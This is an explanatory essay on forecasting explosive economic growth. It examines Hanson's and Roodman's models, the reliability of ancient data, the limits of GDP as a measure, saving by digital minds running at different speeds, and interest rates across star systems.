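Hanson (1998) interprets the same history as a few long periods of steady growth separated by jumps. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* fits two formulas to estimates of world output over two million years. One adds up four exponential curves, and the other blends three, with a parameter for how gradually each era gives way to the next.

| Era | Doubling time, sum of four curves | Doubling time, blend of three |
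|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Transition to industry | 58 years | |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |
| Next era, if the jump resembles an earlier one | 18 days to 4 years | 9 to 16 days |

The two formulas have average errors of 1.8% and 1.7%, so they describe the past about equally well. Yet their forecasts for the next era range from nine days to four years, a 160-fold difference. Hanson prefers the blend, which gives the faster and narrower forecast. One of the jumps he projects from is the change from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human foraging, but the growth of animal brains isn't economic growth.

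Hanson tested both formulas by fitting them only to data up to 1900 and comparing their predictions with later growth. The sum of four curves predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and the blend, his preferred formula, predicted 22-fold. Output in his data actually grew 37-fold, so the blend did worse.

Recent data allow a second test of the blend. In it, farming and industry contribute equally in 2020, so growth that year should be the average of their two rates, about 5.5% a year. According to figures in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is 3.6% a year. Hanson's data include an allowance for new kinds of goods, which might add 0.7 points, but growth would still be well below 5.5%.

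His dates for the next jump are even less reliable. If the industrial era lasts for as many doublings of output as the foraging or farming era did, the blend gives a date of 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting give dates between 2067 and 2120.

### How good are the ancient data?

Both accounts depend on numbers that nobody recorded at the time. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) traces Michael Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (What We Owe the Future, 2023) reviews six population datasets and describes the method behind all of them as "educated guess-work".

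Small errors matter because early growth was slow. If the estimate for the year 1 is wrong by a factor of 1.5, the estimated annual growth rate over the next 1,500 years is off by 0.027 percentage points. That is almost as large as the growth rate Davidson reports for 5000 BCE.

Garfinkel concludes that a single jump around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration. A commenter on his post points out that a model with separate eras has more adjustable parameters, which makes it easier to fit, and that growth since 1500, where the data are best, did accelerate fairly continuously. Roodman's results count against continuous acceleration. For each date, he fitted a model of continuous acceleration with random shocks to the earlier data, then compared its simulations with what happened next. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90%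 of the simulations, and output since 1990 was low relative to them.

The best evidence for a feedback loop between population and ideas may be Kremer's study, which Davidson describes, of five regions that lost contact with one another around 10,000 BCE. The study compares rankings, so it doesn't need precise growth rates. By 1500, the regions' ranking by technology exactly matched their ranking by initial population, which would happen by chance one time in 120. But Davidson notes that Eurasia also started with better plants and animals to domesticate, and five regions are too few to separate the two explanations.

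History is evidence that growth rates can rise a lot, but it is little help in predicting the size or date of the next rise. An engineering estimate of how fast factories can copy themselves is a better guide to the speed of growth than a third or fourth point on Hanson's chart.

### Infinite output at a finite date

In some of the formulas for automated research, output reaches infinity within decades. In Roodman's model, nearly every simulated path that started from 2019 went to infinity, with a median date of 2047, even though he had added random shocks in the hope of making this outcome possible rather than inevitable.

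An example from Roodman shows where the infinity comes from. An economy has one unit each of labour, machines, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to add one unit to each input. Doubling the labour, machines and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. In the next generation, reinvestment is four times as large, so each input rises from 2 to 6 and output rises from 4 to 36.

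Continuing the arithmetic gives 1,764 after three generations and 3.3 million after four. Growth is extremely fast, but output is finite in every generation. If people reinvest ten times per generation instead of once, output after one generation is 38 instead of 4. With a thousand rounds it would be far higher, and if reinvestment is continuous, as it is in models that use calculus, output is infinite after exactly one generation. The infinity comes from assuming that people can turn output into new workers, machines and ideas without delay.

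Real projects take time, so von Foerster's formula fails before its final date. It fails once it requires faster growth than is physically possible. The formula requires a growth rate of 1 divided by the number of years left. Even if half of humanity gave birth every year and nobody died, population would grow only about 50% a year, so it could not follow the formula from late 2024 onward.

The machine economy with automated research, which reached infinity after about 29 years, requires 51% growth in year 20 and about 110% in year 25. Binder's better-supported estimates for automated factories go up to about 100%. The formula is therefore usable for the first twenty years, but its last four years require faster growth than these estimates support.

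Energy provides a second check. If energy use grew in proportion to output, the economy in Roodman's example would need 1,764 times its initial energy supply by the third generation. If the initial supply were today's energy use, that would be more than a tenth of the sunlight reaching the Earth.

Davidson also argues that a model can be informative within a limited range and useless outside it. This was his reply to critics who reject these models because infinite output is absurd. He is right, as long as the model's users say where the range ends. Changing a model to keep output finite doesn't necessarily restore steady growth. When Roodman included natural resources that production uses up, output in his model surged, exhausted the resources and collapsed.

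Output in the AK model can reach infinity too, if the exponent on capital is even slightly above 1. The Foundation for American Innovation points this out in objecting that the model needs an exponent of exactly 1. The table shows how a stock of machines multiplies if it grows 15% a year at first, compounded continuously, and nothing wears out.

| Exponent on capital | After 20 years | After 100 years | In the end |
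|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 16-fold | 73,000-fold | Growth fades toward zero |
| 1 | 20-fold | 3.3 million-fold | Growth stays at 15% |
| 1.05 | 26-fold | 1.1 trillion-fold | Infinite after 133 years |

The criticism is fair for the last column, since nobody can measure the exponent precisely enough to choose between the three rows. The choice hardly matters for the first 20 years, so the AK model is much more reliable for describing two decades of growth than two centuries.

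### What real GDP would measure

Even if a formula stays within physical limits, the output it predicts may stop being a meaningful measure. Real GDP combines bread, haircuts and software into one figure. Statisticians calculate how much the quantity of each good grew during the year, average those growth rates using each good's share of spending as its weight, and link the yearly results into a chain.

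Weighting each good's growth by its share of spending works well while those shares change slowly. It works less well when new goods arrive quickly, as Phil Trammell explains in an interview with Epoch AI. A new good is expensive, so few people buy it and its weight is small. As it gets cheaper, people buy much more and its share of spending rises. Once everyone has plenty, further price cuts barely increase sales, and the share falls again. Food has gone through all these stages. Most of the weight in GDP therefore belongs to goods that are neither new nor abundant.

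Suppose that machines do all the work and every year double the output of almost everything people bought a decade ago. Those goods are now so cheap that they take only 5% of spending. The other 95% goes to newer products that are hard to make, and their output grows 3% a year. Measured growth is 0.05 × 100% + 0.95 × 3%, or about 8%. This is Baumol's cost disease again, except that no shortage of human workers limits output. Trammell doubts that it could keep growth near today's level forever, but he thinks it could keep measured growth fairly stable for a while as the world became unrecognisable.

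GDP growth can also overstate how much people's lives improve. Trammell imagines an empire whose people can consume nothing but horses. Ten horses count as twice as much output as five, so GDP can grow without limit as the herds do. Yet no number of horses would give anyone the life of a middle-class American today. A forecast that output will rise a thousandfold could describe an economy with more of the same goods or one with new inventions, and the growth rate alone doesn't distinguish between them.

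Measured output in a chained index can also depend on the order of events. Suppose half the population spends everything on music and the other half spends everything on travel. The output of music doubles while the music lovers hold 90% of all income, so the index rises 86%. The output of music then halves while the travellers hold 90% of income. Music now has a weight of 10%, so the index falls 7%. Incomes then return to where they began. People make and consume the same things as at the start, but measured output is 73% higher. Repeating this cycle ten times would multiply measured output by more than 200.

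Trammell's general result is that the final GDP figure can be any number unless everyone has the same tastes, those tastes never change, and people spend the same fraction of their income on each good however rich they are. None of these conditions holds today. GDP is still useful because tastes and incomes change little within a year. It would be much less useful if most buyers in an economy had come into existence only recently.

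Historical growth rates already depend on large judgement calls of this kind. DeLong (1998) estimated that about three-quarters of world spending goes to goods that didn't exist in 1800. To allow for this, he "somewhat arbitrarily" multiplied the growth of output per person since 1800 by four. That adds 0.7 percentage points a year over two centuries, and Hanson's data include this adjustment.

A gap between GDP growth and growth in physical quantities would be a warning that GDP is no longer measuring growth well. If electricity use, steel production and computing power all double in a year while GDP grows 8%, the physical figures describe what machines are doing more accurately, but they don't show whether anyone is better off.

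Trammell also suggests a measure of how close an industry is to running without people. It is the share of spending on the industry's product that ends up as income for owners of capital instead of workers, counting the income earned at every supplier. If that share were 100%, production could continue even if everyone died. For American semiconductors it is about half and has hardly changed, although the detailed data are published only every five years and are always out of date.

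### Minds that are not households

Growth models also have to specify who saves, and they usually assume a typical household with fixed tastes, fixed impatience and a predictable number of members. The Ramsey rule, for example, uses a discount rate and η, the elasticity of marginal utility. Economists estimate both from people whose minds all run at the same speed.

A digital mind could run at any speed its hardware allows. Suppose it discounts the future by 1% for every year it experiences. At ten times human speed it experiences ten years in each calendar year, so it discounts the future by 10% per calendar year. The table uses the 45% return from the earlier saving examples and an η of 1.5.

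| Speed compared with a human | Discount rate per calendar year | Growth of consumption it would choose |
|---|---|---|
| One thousandth | 0.001% | 30% |
| Same | 1% | 29% |
| 10 times | 10% | 23% |
| 45 times | 45% | 0% |
| 100 times | 100% | −37% |

All five minds have the same tastes. The slow one saves for centuries, while the fastest would rather use up its wealth within a few calendar years, which it experiences as a few centuries. An economy with both has no typical household, and its growth rate would depend on which minds owned the machines.

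Pausing is the extreme case of running slowly. In Marginal Revolution's *The theory of interstellar trade* (2008), the economist Tyler Cowen asks what would stop someone from leaving a penny in the bank, taking a very fast spaceflight and returning rich. Because of relativity, hardly any time would have passed for the traveller. Cowen's traveller has to pay for fuel, but a digital mind could switch itself off instead. At 5% interest, its savings would grow to 131 times their original value over a century it didn't experience.

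If many savers did this, interest rates could no longer reflect human impatience. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) describes a slow mode of the world economy, in which human discount rates limit returns, and a fast mode, in which the world's total wealth limits investment. Minds that can skip the waiting would make the limit set by discount rates much weaker.

Tastes may not stay fixed either. Trammell points out that new goods can change how much consumption people will give up for safety. In Jones's calculations, people are cautious because there is an upper bound on their satisfaction. An immortality pill, or a device that produced intense joy, could raise that bound and so make them more reckless. The owner of a digital mind could also change its tastes deliberately. Editing the mind to want less would raise its saving rate, and economists would have no fixed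 preferences for judging whether it was now richer or poorer.

Counting the household's members raises problems beyond choosing whom to include in income per head. Trammell imagines someone sitting in an ice bath, in pain all over, when a surgeon cuts the connection between the two halves of the brain. If that leaves two separate streams of experience, a simple count of minds doubles the number of sufferers, even though each feels the cold on only half of the body. If digital minds could merge and divide, the question of how to count them would arise every day, and a model that takes population as an input can't settle it.

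A useful check on any growth model is whether it takes impatience, tastes and population as given or lets somebody in the economy choose them. Once they are choices, the Ramsey rule can still describe what one particular mind would do, but not what society as a whole would do.

### Prices between stars

Standard models also assume one market with one interest rate. Prices can spread only as fast as messages, which take more than four years to reach even the nearest star.

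*The Theory of Interstellar Trade* (Krugman, 2010), which the economist Paul Krugman wrote as a joke in 1978, considers merchants who send goods to a distant planet and bring others home. Time passes more slowly on a fast ship than on the planets, so it isn't obvious which clock to use in calculating the interest on the cargo. Krugman's first theorem, which Javier (2015) quotes in full, is that the planets' clocks are the right ones. This is because the merchant could have bought bonds instead, and bonds pay interest by the clock at home.

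A ship travelling at half the speed of light would take 17 years, measured at home, to reach a star 4.25 light-years away and return. On board, the trip would last 14.7 years. At 5% interest, the cargo it brings back must be worth at least 2.3 times what the merchant spent, because a bond would have grown that much in 17 years. A merchant who used the ship's clock would calculate only 2.05 times and could lose money.

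Krugman's second theorem is that competition tends to equalise interest rates on the two planets, even though nobody can travel between them quickly. Relativity hardly affects this result. According to Scientific American's *Krugman’s Theory of Interstellar Trade*, nearby stars move so slowly relative to one another that their clocks differ by barely a millionth of a percent.

Delay is a much bigger problem. View from LL2's *Space arbitrage* notes that the second theorem assumes merchants can forecast prices perfectly over very long periods. In an economy that grows 2% a year, a price report from 4.25 light-years away describes a market that has since grown 9%. If both economies double every year, the market is 19 times larger by the time the report arrives, and 360 times larger by the time an order gets back. No trader could forecast prices that far ahead with any confidence.

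Fast growth would also make most cargo unprofitable. At 30% interest, the goods from the 17-year trip would have to be worth 87 times their cost. If capital doubled every year, the figure would be 131,000. A Scientific American article predicts that the main traded goods will be ideas, software and art, since they can travel by radio and every star system has its own metals. But a seller in another star system has no easy way to make a distant customer pay, and Krugman's bonds would work only if somebody enforced them.

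The same thing happens on a smaller scale with fast minds. Light takes about eight minutes to travel between the Sun and the Earth. To a mind that runs a thousand times faster than a human, a message from the Earth to a factory near the Sun would seem to take nearly six days. Hanson writes in IEEE Spectrum that he expects fast growth to favour local production for similar reasons.

A single interest rate describes an economy reasonably well only if messages can cross it in much less time than the economy takes to double. The whole solar system would meet this condition even if its economy doubled every few weeks. Two neighbouring stars would meet it at 2% annual growth but not at 100%. When the condition isn't met, it makes more sense to model each star system as a separate economy with its own prices.

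Physical calculations survive all of these failures, because they don't depend on anybody's tastes or on a price index.

| Assumption | What breaks it | What can still be calculated |
|---|---|---|
| The feedback between output, workers and ideas stays the same | Families have fewer children, or machines become workers | The fastest doubling time that factories and power supplies allow |
| People reinvest output instantly and never run short of inputs | The formula needs doublings faster than anyone can build, or more energy than exists | The doublings left before a limit, such as 44 from today's energy use to the Sun's whole output |
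| Tastes and spending shares change slowly | New goods and new kinds of buyers replace the old ones | Energy use, tonnes of material and computing power |
| A typical household has fixed tastes, speed and numbers | Owners copy, pause, speed up, edit or merge minds | The energy and hardware that a given amount of thinking needs |
| One market sets prices and interest rates | Messages take longer than the economy takes to double | Travel times, and the energy and mass within reach of each star system |
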